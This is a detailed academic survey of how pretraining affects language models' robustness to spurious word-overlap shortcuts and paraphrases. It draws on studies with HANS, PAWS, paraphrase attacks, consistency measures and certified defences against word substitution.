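A single HANS score for BERT is unreliable. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Clean accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on lexical-overlap examples where the shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%. On swaps such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. Even the worst run on lexical overlap beat ESIM's 1%, but chance could easily decide a comparison between two pretrained models. *UNMASK* (2026) again found low scores for ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, with averages of 10%, 1% and 5% on the three shortcuts over three runs.

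### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of pretraining by comparing the smaller BERT trained from pretrained weights with the same model trained from random weights. Besides HANS, the study used PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that contain the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

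| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| Larger BERT, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, same size as smaller BERT | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |

A model that always predicted entailment would score 50% on HANS, so the unpretrained BERT had learned nothing useful for this test. Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, and pretraining on more text raised it by about as much again. On PAWS, however, pretraining lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Pretraining therefore does not always protect a model against misleading word overlap.

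Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model learn from rare counterexamples in its training data. MultiNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, yet the premise doesn't entail it. To test this explanation, they removed pairs without entailment from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. The pretrained models therefore still needed some counterexamples in their training data.

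The improvement was also greatest where counterexamples were most common. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the lexical-overlap shortcut. Pretrained BERT scored 75.8% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

These counterexamples take longer to learn than ordinary examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier work stopped training sooner, which explains why it reported only 53.8% on HANS for the same BERT. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off may lose much of the benefit of pretraining.

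The explanation also has to account for PAWS, because the Quora data contains 247 similar counterexamples. Tu and colleagues suggest that these are too few for such a difficult pattern. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their meaning can depend on fine details of word order. When they trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each kind, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

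Training BERT on related tasks at the same time helped it make better use of the few counterexamples in the Quora data. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, but only to 38.2% when Tu and colleagues removed those counterexamples.

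## How pretrained models fare against paraphrases

A paraphrase can change most of a sentence's words and their order, so it gives an attacker far more freedom than a synonym or a typo. It can also go wrong more easily, because the rewritten sentence can lose a detail that the right answer depends on. The results of a paraphrase test therefore depend heavily on how the researchers produced the paraphrases and removed the bad ones.

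### Ways to reword a sentence

The simplest method is back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language and back. Huang and colleagues did this through Russian, French and Japanese, and kept the version that a sentence encoder scored as closest to the original. "List job using sql", a request to a database of job listings, became "what kind of work do you have with sql".

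Back-translation often leaves a sentence's structure unchanged. To force bigger changes, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues built a generator that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure (*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, 2018). Two of them had already produced more than 50 million pairs of English sentences by translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English. The team used a parser to label the structure of both sentences in each pair, then trained an LSTM-based network to produce one sentence from the other, given the structure it should have.

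The user specifies only the top two levels of the grammatical tree, and another network fills in the rest. One such template consists of a prepositional phrase, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Crowd workers rated 62% of a sample of these paraphrases as correct and grammatical, 19% as correct but ungrammatical, and 18% as not paraphrases. Paraphrases made by back-translation received about the same ratings.

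Huang and colleagues used a network that changes only the order of a sentence's words. For example, it turned "what state is the largest in population" into "the largest population is in what state".

Style transfer rewrites a sentence in the style of another kind of text. Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used it as an attack and report that it beat earlier attacks in many respects. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) describes how the attack works. Five networks, trained on the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets, each generate ten versions of a sentence. The attacker runs all 50 through the classifier and, if several cause errors, keeps the one most similar to the original.

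Researchers also generate paraphrases with commercial writing tools and large language models. Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, used the paraphrasing tool Quillbot, which changed "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" to "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?" Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected paraphrases from GPT-3, a smaller paraphrasing model and crowd workers. The workers' paraphrases differed more from the originals in wording and structure. On three of four datasets, RoBERTa answered the workers' paraphrases less consistently than the automatic ones, so a test that relies on automatic paraphrases may make a model look more robust than it is.

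An attack's success rate also depends on how many paraphrases it uses. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, which is a simplification, an attack would succeed 40% of the time with ten paraphrases and 92% with fifty. Huang and colleagues' back-translation test uses one paraphrase of each question, Iyyer and colleagues use ten, and the style-transfer attack uses fifty, so their success rates are not comparable, even for the same model.

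### Results without a pretrained encoder

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two LSTMs that used GloVe vectors. They call these models "pretrained" only because the models had already been trained on their tasks. One model labelled film-review sentences from SST as positive or negative, and the other judged entailment between short sentences from the SICK dataset. They counted an input as broken if the model classified it correctly but misclassified at least one of ten paraphrases. Crowd workers then labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases from each task.

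| Task and type of paraphrase | Inputs broken | Successful paraphrases that kept their label | Inputs broken after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, controlled structure | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Entailment, controlled structure | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Entailment, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

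The film-review model had a clean accuracy of 83.1%, so controlled paraphrases overturned about half of its correct answers. Excluding paraphrases that changed the correct label, controlled paraphrases caused errors on roughly 32% of all inputs and back-translation on roughly 14%. Forcing a new structure therefore did more than twice as much damage on this task.

Adding controlled paraphrases to the training data improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But the test paraphrases used the same templates as the training ones, so the gain may be smaller for other structures. Iyyer and colleagues did not run the attack on a pretrained encoder, so their experiment provides a baseline but does not measure the benefit of pretraining.

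Huang and colleagues provide a similar baseline for semantic parsers. They tested Seq2Seq, Coarse2Fine and TranX, none of which uses a pretrained encoder, on questions about job listings (Jobs), geography (GeoQuery) and flights (ATIS). The table gives the share of correctly parsed questions that were still parsed correctly after each alteration, from the least to the most robust parser.

| Alteration | Jobs | GeoQuery | ATIS |
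|---|---|---|---|
| One function word inserted | 92–96% | 82–96% | 93–95% |
| Near-synonym substituted | 97–98% | 77–81% | 77–80% |
| Back-translation | 49–65% | 57–64% | 73–80% as printed |
| Reordering | 43–73% | 38–54% | 54–59% |

Two back-translation figures for ATIS appear to be copying errors. The paper gives 79.88% for Coarse2Fine and 76.56% for TranX, the same as its figures for near-synonyms. They are also too high to be possible. Coarse2Fine parsed 86.6% of the original questions correctly but only 63.3% of the back-translated ones, so at most 73% of its correct answers can have remained correct. The same calculation gives a maximum of 72% for TranX. The averages printed below the column imply about 72% and 71%, so the range for back-translation across all three datasets is probably 49–73%, not 49–80%. Some GeoQuery figures also exceed the maximum calculated this way, so the table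 is best read as approximate.

Whatever the exact figures, rewording did much more harm than inserting a word. Changes of meaning probably explain only a small part of this, because a reworded question was kept only if at least two of three crowd workers agreed that it still meant the same. 82% of the back-translations and 61% of the reorderings passed this check. It was not perfect, however, and accepted "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi" as a rewording of "what is the lowest point in mississippi".

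The scoring also somewhat overstates the damage, because a parser has to reproduce the expected query exactly. For the reworded SQL question above, Seq2Seq searched for jobs in which SQL was an application instead of a language, which is a real error. Coarse2Fine and TranX chose the right condition but wrote it twice, which also counts as a failure even though the repetition doesn't change which jobs match.

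Huang and colleagues then altered a random fifth of the training questions with each method and added the altered questions to the training data. All three parsers became more robust, with the largest gains on reworded questions and near-synonyms, even though nobody had checked that the added questions kept their original meaning. Accuracy on the original questions did not change significantly.

### Varying the amount of pretraining

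Srikanth and colleagues come closest to measuring what pretraining contributes. They took 1,000 reasoning problems and asked crowd workers to reword part of each. One author checked every result, which left 7,782 valid rewordings. In three of their four datasets, the model has to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one problem, two men are walking with skateboards, and the conclusion is that they are heading to a skate park. The new fact "Both men are adjusting their wheels as they walk" became "As they stride along, both men are changing the settings on their wheels". A version in which the men re-wax their boards was rejected because it states a different fact.

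They measured how often a model gets the same result on two wordings of one problem. Let $\theta$ be the share of a problem's wordings that the model answers correctly. Two randomly chosen wordings are both answered correctly with probability $\theta^2$ and both incorrectly with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Averaging over problems gives the consistency:

$$P_C = E[\theta^2] + E[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

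Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in consistency. A model that answers every wording of 80% of the problems correctly and every wording of the rest incorrectly is 80% accurate and has a consistency of 100%, while a model that answers 80% of the wordings of each problem correctly is also 80% accurate but has a consistency of 68%.

Consistency tends to rise with accuracy, so it can't by itself show that a model handles rewording better. Two further quantities help. With $A$ as the accuracy over all wordings, the chance that a model answers a second wording incorrectly after answering the first correctly is

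$$L = \frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A}$$

This resembles an attack success rate, but for a single rewording that nobody chose for its effect on the model. The other quantity is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording instead of from differences between problems:

$$w = \frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)}$$

Srikanth and colleagues define $w$ in their analysis. Combining the two formulas gives $L = w(1-A)$, so a model can lose fewer correct answers either because wording affects it less (lower $w$) or because it is more accurate (higher $A$).

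The table shows their results for an LSTM with GloVe vectors and two pretrained encoders, the larger RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The last two columns are calculated with these formulas from the accuracy and consistency they report.

| Problems and model | Accuracy on rewordings | Consistency | Correct answers lost, $L$ | Variation from wording, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described scenes, LSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 21% | 54% |
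| Described scenes, RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 6% | 38% |
| Described scenes, DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 10% | 51% |
| Everyday events, LSTM | 61.1% | 74.8% | 21% | 53% |
| Everyday events, RoBERTa | 77.9% | 87.1% | 8% | 37% |
| Everyday events, DeBERTa | 81.8% | 87.3% | 8% | 43% |
| Social norms, LSTM | 59.7% | 72.8% | 23% | 57% |
| Social norms, RoBERTa | 87.8% | 91.9% | 5% | 38% |
| Social norms, DeBERTa | 78.6% | 83.7% | 10% | 48% |

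Both pretrained models were more accurate than the LSTM on the rewordings and lost a much smaller share of their correct answers, as expected under both forms of the claim. On described scenes, wording accounted for nearly as much of the variation in DeBERTa's results as in the LSTM's, so much of DeBERTa's advantage came from its higher accuracy.

RoBERTa's lead over DeBERTa may partly reflect how Srikanth and colleagues chose the problems. They sampled evenly across levels of RoBERTa's confidence, which gave them many more hard problems than an ordinary test set has. They then reweighted the results to compensate. This correction suits RoBERTa best and may work less well for the other models.

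On the fourth dataset, where the model picks the better of two explanations for a story, the LSTM had a consistency of 100%. Its accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing, so it had apparently learned to always give the same answer.

The LSTM also differs from the pretrained models in architecture and size, as in most such comparisons. Srikanth and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment on the three datasets in the table. They used RoBERTa models that other researchers had pretrained from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and the standard smaller RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. All had 125 million weights except the 1-million-token model, which had 45 million. They fine-tuned every model on the same data with the same settings.

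Accuracy and consistency both rose with every increase in pretraining. Consistency rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. The share of variation due to wording fell over this range, then stayed roughly constant. Since $L = w(1-A)$, the models must have kept losing fewer correct answers to rewording beyond 100 million tokens, but only because they were becoming more accurate overall.

This is good evidence that pretraining itself helps with paraphrases. It also suggests that a model learns most of what it will learn about equivalent wordings from a small fraction of the text used for BERT. However, the experiment includes no model without pretraining, and the difference in size between the models could explain part of the first improvement, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The experiment also doesn't show how the models would fare against an attacker who searched for the most harmful paraphrase.

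### Errors that remain in pretrained models

Most other studies of paraphrases test pretrained models without a comparable unpretrained one, so they measure only the weakness that remains after pretraining. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) tested models that interpret requests to a voice assistant or chatbot. For "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the model has to identify the intent (playing music) and the words that fill each slot (the artist). They fine-tuned BERT for both tasks on ATIS and on Snips, a more varied set of requests, and tested it on seven kinds of noise they had seen in real conversations. One kind was paraphrases, which trained staff wrote. For example, "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" became "can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC".

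Sengupta and colleagues report that the paraphrases lowered BERT's intent accuracy on ATIS by 18.6 points, to 77.8%. Only synonyms (76.8%) and text in capital letters (72.2%) lowered it more, while misspellings had almost no effect. Slot labelling fell by only 3 points, probably because the paraphrase writers had to leave the slot words unchanged. On Snips, intent accuracy fell by just 0.2 points, to 98.5%. They suggest that BERT overfitted to the narrow range of phrasing in the ATIS training data, and note that the ATIS paraphrases also differed more from their originals than the Snips ones did.

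Adding back-translated requests to the training data raised accuracy on the ATIS paraphrases to 91.4%, while adding synonyms instead raised it to 91.0%. A mixture of all the kinds of noise also gave 91.4% and worked well across the other tests. The mixture raised intent accuracy on noisy text by an average of 10.8 points over the two datasets, and the slot-labelling score by 15 points.

An earlier version of the same work casts doubt on the size of these effects. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) report that BERT's accuracy on what appear to be the same 217 ATIS paraphrases was 90.9% before training on back-translations and 90.5% after. BERT therefore reaches about 91% with this training in both versions, but its accuracy without it is 13 points lower in the later version. For synonyms, accuracy is instead higher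 in the later version, at 76.8% compared with 57.6%. Chance differences between training runs could produce such a pattern, as they did for BERT on HANS, although both versions average over three runs. The added paraphrases could improve accuracy by anywhere from nothing to about 14 points.

Zhuo and colleagues tested Codex, a much larger pretrained model with 175 billion weights, trained on program code as well as ordinary text. They gave it a description of a database, a question and sometimes a few worked examples, and asked it to write an SQL query. Human experts picked the best of ten altered versions of each question. The table shows the share of GeoQuery questions for which Codex's query returned the right answer.

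| Worked examples in the prompt | Original questions | Two words misspelled | Rewritten by Quillbot | Relative drop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 53.9% | 31.9% | 44% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 33% |
| 50 | 84.6% | 82.4% | 57.3% | 32% |

Rewriting the questions lowered accuracy more than any of the other six alterations, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. The same was true on Scholar, a harder set of questions, where accuracy fell from 12.2% to 5.2% when the prompt had no examples. Adding examples raised accuracy on both original and rewritten questions, but the relative drop hardly changed between 5 and 50 examples.

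Including rewritten questions among the examples made little difference. With ten ordinary examples, Codex still correctly answered 77.3% of the questions it had originally got right, averaged across all seven alterations. Adding rewritten versions of the examples raised this to 78.5%, while adding the same number of new ordinary examples raised it to 78.7%. Most of the small gain may therefore come from having more examples rather than from paraphrasing them.

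Codex's result with 50 examples is close to that of Coarse2Fine, which has no pretrained encoder and fell from 86.9% to 56.3% on back-translated GeoQuery questions. The tests differed too much for this to show that pretraining gives no protection. Codex had 50 worked examples instead of 600 training questions, and Zhuo and colleagues split the data more strictly, so that no test query had the same form as a training query. But they accepted any query that returned the right answer, while Huang and colleagues required an exact match, and the two tests also used different paraphrases.

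Entailment models have a smaller but similar weakness. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) introduces 1,126 pairs of original and paraphrased examples and reports that contemporary models changed their predictions on 8–16% of them. This figure includes wrong answers that became right, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller.

### Stance detection, where paraphrases did the least harm

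Other alterations sometimes do more damage than paraphrases. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, studied models that judge whether a text supports or opposes a claim, using ten datasets ranging from tweets to news articles. They paraphrased every test input by translating it into German and back. In separate tests, they added two spelling errors to each input or put "and false is not true" at the start of each sentence.

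They compared the larger BERT, fine-tuned on each dataset separately, with a version that had first been trained on a range of other language tasks and then on all ten stance datasets together. The table gives the average F1 score, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Test inputs | BERT | BERT with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased | 60.1 (2.8%) | 63.8 (4.7%) |
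| Negated phrase added | 59.1 (4.3%) | 58.7 (12.3%) |
| Two spelling errors | 55.7 (9.9%) | 57.7 (13.9%) |

For both models, paraphrases did the least harm and spelling errors the most. The extra training improved the score on paraphrased text but also increased the relative drop, so whether it improved robustness depends on the measure. Both models are pretrained, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining.

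The effect may be small partly because the test was mild. Each text had a single paraphrase, and nobody searched for one that would mislead the model. Predicting a stance label also takes less precision than writing a database query, in which one wrong condition makes the whole answer wrong.

The result is harder to interpret because many of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the original text. When Schiller and colleagues checked 25 samples from each dataset, only 63% had kept their meaning. The share was 36% on two datasets, one of news articles and one from a fact-checking website, and 44% on a set of debate posts. Yet the model with extra training lost only about 6% of its score on these three. If it had relied closely on meaning, such poor paraphrases should have lowered its score more. Schiller and colleagues conclude that BERT relies mainly on certain cue words, which can survive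 a bad translation.

Another possible explanation is that about three-quarters of the pairs in the news articles and debate posts are labeled "unrelated", and a garbled text usually remains unrelated to the claim. This can explain only part of the result, because the F1 score weights every label equally and the fact-checking data has no "unrelated" label.

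## Why paraphrases still cause errors

Pretraining makes models more consistent across paraphrases. One might expect this because pretraining text states many facts and opinions in more than one way, so an encoder could learn to give different wordings of one meaning similar vectors, and the layers above it could then return the same answer for each wording. However, the pretrained models of Zhuo and colleagues and of Sengupta and colleagues still made many errors on reworded questions and requests. These errors have several possible explanations, which can all be true at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

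### Word vectors that shift with the wording

A contextual embedding depends on the whole sentence, so rewording a sentence changes even the vectors of the words it keeps. In *Retrofitting Contextualized Word Embeddings with Paraphrases*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this change in ELMo by calculating the distance between a word's vectors in two paraphrases that share it. The vectors for "bigger" in "How can I make bigger my arms?" and "How do I make my arms bigger?" were further apart than those for "small" and "large" in two unrelated sentences. In the MRPC news sentences, 28.3% of the words shared by two paraphrases had vectors further apart than the average distance between "good" and "bad". They conclude that, because of these shifts, models built on ELMo are not robust to paraphrases.

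The comparison with antonyms makes the problem look worse than it is, because "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts and pretrained networks tend to give them similar vectors. ELMo also separates paraphrases from other pairs to some extent, since the vectors of shared words changed less on average between paraphrases than between sentences with different meanings.

To reduce the shift, Shi and colleagues left ELMo's weights unchanged and inserted a matrix $M$ that transforms each word's input vector $w$ before it enters the network. They trained $M$ on paraphrase pairs to minimise

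$$\sum \big[\, d_{S_1,S_2}(Mw) + \gamma - d_{\hat S_1,\hat S_2}(Mw) \,\big]_+ + \lambda \,\lVert I - M^\top M \rVert_F$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the word's vectors in two sentences. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are paraphrases, and $\hat S_1, \hat S_2$ is the same pair with one sentence replaced by an unrelated sentence containing the word. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so a word stops adding to the sum once its vectors are at least $\gamma$ further apart in the unrelated sentences than in the paraphrases. The last term keeps $M$ close to orthogonal, so $M$ rotates or reflects the input vectors but roughly preserves their lengths and the angles between them. This stops $M$ from mapping all words to one point, but it also prevents $M$ from adjusting words individually. $M$ works only because ELMo's fixed layers respond differently to different directions.

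The table gives the average distance between a shared word's two vectors on test pairs. PAN is another collection of paraphrases.

| Test pairs | ELMo, paraphrases | ELMo, other pairs | Adjusted ELMo, paraphrases | Adjusted ELMo, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3.35 | 3.97 | 1.80 | 4.73 |
| Quora | 3.17 | 4.42 | 1.34 | 5.49 |
| PAN | 4.03 | 6.26 | 1.21 | 6.54 |

The adjustment also helped on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.3% on MR film reviews and from 81.9% to 84.5% on SICK entailment. Some of these gains may come from differences in how the classifiers were trained, because Shi and colleagues took the scores for unadjusted ELMo from another paper. On question answering with Jia and Liang's decoy sentences, a version adjusted on MRPC raised F1 from 41.7 to 47.1 under AddSent and from 53.7 to 57.9 under AddOneSent.

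None of these tests rewords an input to cause an error. The decoy tests leave the question unchanged. Shi and colleagues give no score on unaltered passages, so the relative drop is unknown. Their experiment shows that ELMo's vectors shift and that a simple transformation can reduce the shift, but it does not show that the shift causes errors on paraphrases.

An encoder's output $h$ can change a lot without changing the model's prediction. If the model's last layer scores labels $A$ and $B$ using weight vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$, the choice between them depends on the sign of $(v_A - v_B)^\top h$. Any change in $h$ perpendicular to $v_A - v_B$, however large, has no effect on this choice.

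Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs that many shifts are harmless in this way. They gave pretrained models incomplete statements of fact in several wordings, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", each followed by a blank. The vectors at the blank clustered mainly by wording and much less by what the statement was about. But the strength of the clustering was almost uncorrelated with how consistently a model filled the blank, except in one version of BERT, where the correlation was about 0.4.

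### What masked-word training rewards

BERT's main pretraining task hides or replaces some words and minimises

$$-\sum_{i \in H} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $H$ is the set of selected positions, $x_i$ is the original word at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text. No term in this sum compares two sentences, so training doesn't reward the encoder for giving equal vectors to equal meanings. It can even do the opposite. "The result depends ___ the weather" needs "on", while "The result varies ___ the weather" needs "with". The sentences mean nearly the same, but an encoder that gave both blanks the same vector could not predict both words.

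BERT might still learn similar vectors for paraphrases in the way that GloVe learns similar vectors for synonyms, even though its objective doesn't explicitly reward this. GloVe's objective has no explicit reward for it either, but synonyms end up with similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

Measurements of sentence similarity suggest that BERT's pretraining does only a little to give paraphrases similar vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) averaged BERT's vectors over each sentence and compared the cosine similarity between sentences with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.55, and only 0.29 for the vector of the special token that often stands for the whole input. Averaged GloVe vectors did better than both. *SBERT-WK* (2020) also found averaged BERT vectors worse than a method based on static embeddings. When *Sentence-BERT* trained the encoder further on pairs of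 sentences, the correlation rose substantially, as one would expect if the pretraining objective had been the problem.

BERT's vectors may contain the information even when the cosine correlation is low, since a few dominant directions can distort the cosine and a trained classifier could learn to ignore them. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, therefore used both cosine correlation and a classifier to test two-word phrases in BERT and four other pretrained Transformers. On ordinary phrase pairs, the vectors agreed well with human ratings, and a small classifier trained on them identified paraphrases with high accuracy. They then removed word overlap as a clue. For the ratings, they kept only pairs with the same two words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law", and the correlation fell below 0.3 in every model. For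 the classifier, they fixed the overlap at exactly half, so that it had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" but reject "data infrastructure". Its accuracy was at best about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yu and Ettinger conclude that the vectors mostly encode which words a phrase contains. If the same is true of sentences, a model will tend to treat paraphrases that share few words as different, and sentences with the same words as equivalent even when their meanings differ. But two-word phrases are unusual input for these encoders, and the paraphrase labels came from an automatically scored database, so labeling errors may have lowered the classifier's accuracy.

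### Same words, different meaning

The PAWS dataset tests whether models mistake sentences for paraphrases because they share words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it because existing datasets contain few pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Among about 1,000 Quora pairs with identical sets of words, only 20% differ in meaning, so a model trained on Quora can do well by calling every such pair a paraphrase.

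Zhang and colleagues used software to swap words of the same type within a sentence, then used a language model to select fluent results. Most of these swaps changed the meaning. To get enough true paraphrases, they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The table gives each model's accuracy when trained on Quora alone and when trained on Quora plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs. Of these models, only BERT has a pretrained encoder.

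| Model | Quora test, trained on Quora | PAWS test, trained on Quora | PAWS test, PAWS pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| LSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the PAWS pairs derived from Quora are paraphrases, so BERT's 33.5% accuracy is close to what a model would score by labeling every pair a paraphrase. Pretraining on billions of words did not stop BERT from learning that shortcut. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy by more than 51 points, while its accuracy on Quora stayed at 90.5%. DIIN, which has about 590,000 weights and no pretrained encoder, improved almost as much. The bag-of-words model, which records little about word order, learned almost nothing from the same pairs.

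BERT's jump to 85% on PAWS suggests that it could use word order once the labelled data required it, and that its earlier errors came at least as much from the Quora data as from masked-word training. PAWS is nevertheless often taken as evidence that pretrained models are insensitive to word order.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested the objective more directly by changing the pretraining text. They pretrained copies of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence, then fine-tuned them on normal text. On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, accuracy was 94.5% with ordinary pretraining and 89.7% with pretraining on shuffled words. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 56.6%, about the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". Shuffling groups of four words instead of single words gave 94.3%. Across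 all the accuracy-based tasks, shuffling single words lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points.

Most of the benefit of masked-word training on these tasks therefore came from learning which words occur together, and the models learned much of what they needed to know about word order during fine-tuning. This fits the view that the masked-word objective doesn't push an encoder to represent the meaning of whole sentences, but it doesn't show that the objective causes errors on paraphrases, because Sinha and colleagues didn't compare the models on reworded inputs.

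The facts test of Elazar and colleagues comes closer, because it rewords the input and involves no fine-tuning. They wrote 328 wordings of 38 relations, such as where a person was born, and had the models choose from a list of possible answers. The most consistent model, the larger BERT, gave the same answer to two wordings only 61.1% of the time. For Adriaan Pauw, it correctly filled the blank after "was born in" with Amsterdam, but filled the blank after "is native to" with Madagascar. When two wordings differed only in syntax, it gave the same answer 67.5% of the time.

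Some of this inconsistency comes from the model guessing at facts it never learned. The larger BERT's consistency was 65.2% on facts where it answered at least one wording correctly, compared with 48.1% where it answered none correctly. Guessing may also explain why the small RoBERTas' consistency did not rise steadily with pretraining here, although it did when Srikanth and colleagues tested the same models. It was 37.1% after 1 million tokens, 29.8% after 10 million, 31.5% after 100 million and 50.6% after 1 billion. The 1-million-token model was also smaller than the rest, so its figure is hard to compare with the others.

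### More rewordings than a synonym list can hold

Most arguments and guarantees about robustness cover much smaller changes than a paraphrase can make. For example, Hsieh and colleagues' theorem about self-attention covers the replacement of a single word.

Suppose a sentence has ten words and each has five synonyms. Every position then has six options, including the original word, so the number of versions is

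$$6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$$

This set contains more versions of a sentence than an attacker or a tester would usually try, but it leaves out nearly all the ways people reword sentences. For example, every version of "Yesterday the committee approved a new budget for the school" in the set has ten words, each either the original word at that position or one of its synonyms. The set excludes "The committee approved a new budget for the school yesterday" because "the" is not a synonym of "yesterday". It also excludes "The committee passed the school's new budget yesterday" because that sentence has only eight words.

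If the sentence can take $k$ different structures, and each allows equally many synonym choices, the original structure accounts for only $1/k$ of the paraphrases. With ten structures, 90% of the paraphrases lie outside the set. Longer synonym lists don't change this share, because they add versions to every structure equally. The figure of 60 million is also high for a real sentence. If only "committee", "approved", "new", "budget" and "school" have synonyms, the set shrinks to $6^5 = 7{,}776$ versions.

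Some defences come with a proof that no version in such a set can change the model's answer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first models with a proof of this kind for text. Their method starts from the vectors of all the words allowed at position $i$, the set $S(x,i)$, and finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate $j$:

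$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

These limits form a box that contains every allowed word vector. The method then uses each layer's limits to calculate the next layer's. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case within the final limits, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the answer. Long film reviews have a median of $10^{31}$ versions, yet the calculation took five seconds for 1,000 reviews. A convolutional network trained in this way was provably correct on all versions of 74.2% of reviews, whereas a genetic attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one to 7.9%. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

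Each box belongs to one position. Inserting a word near the start moves every later word to a position with a different box, so the proof no longer applies. Jia and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions, and they describe the robustness it does cover as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

The method is also hard to apply to BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains that the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to prove anything. The paper uses a different technique and certifies 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews, again only against word substitution.

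Other methods classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take the most common label. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) masks random words and allows an attacker to put any word at all in a limited share of positions. A small example shows why the share must be limited. If each copy of a ten-word text leaves two words visible and the attacker has changed one, the chance that a copy contains no changed word is

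$$\binom{9}{2} \Big/ \binom{10}{2} = \frac{36}{45} = 80\%$$

If the attacker has changed five words, the chance falls to $10/45$, or 22%. The attacker may then have influenced 78% of the votes, so the remaining votes can't form a majority. A paraphrase often changes five or more words.

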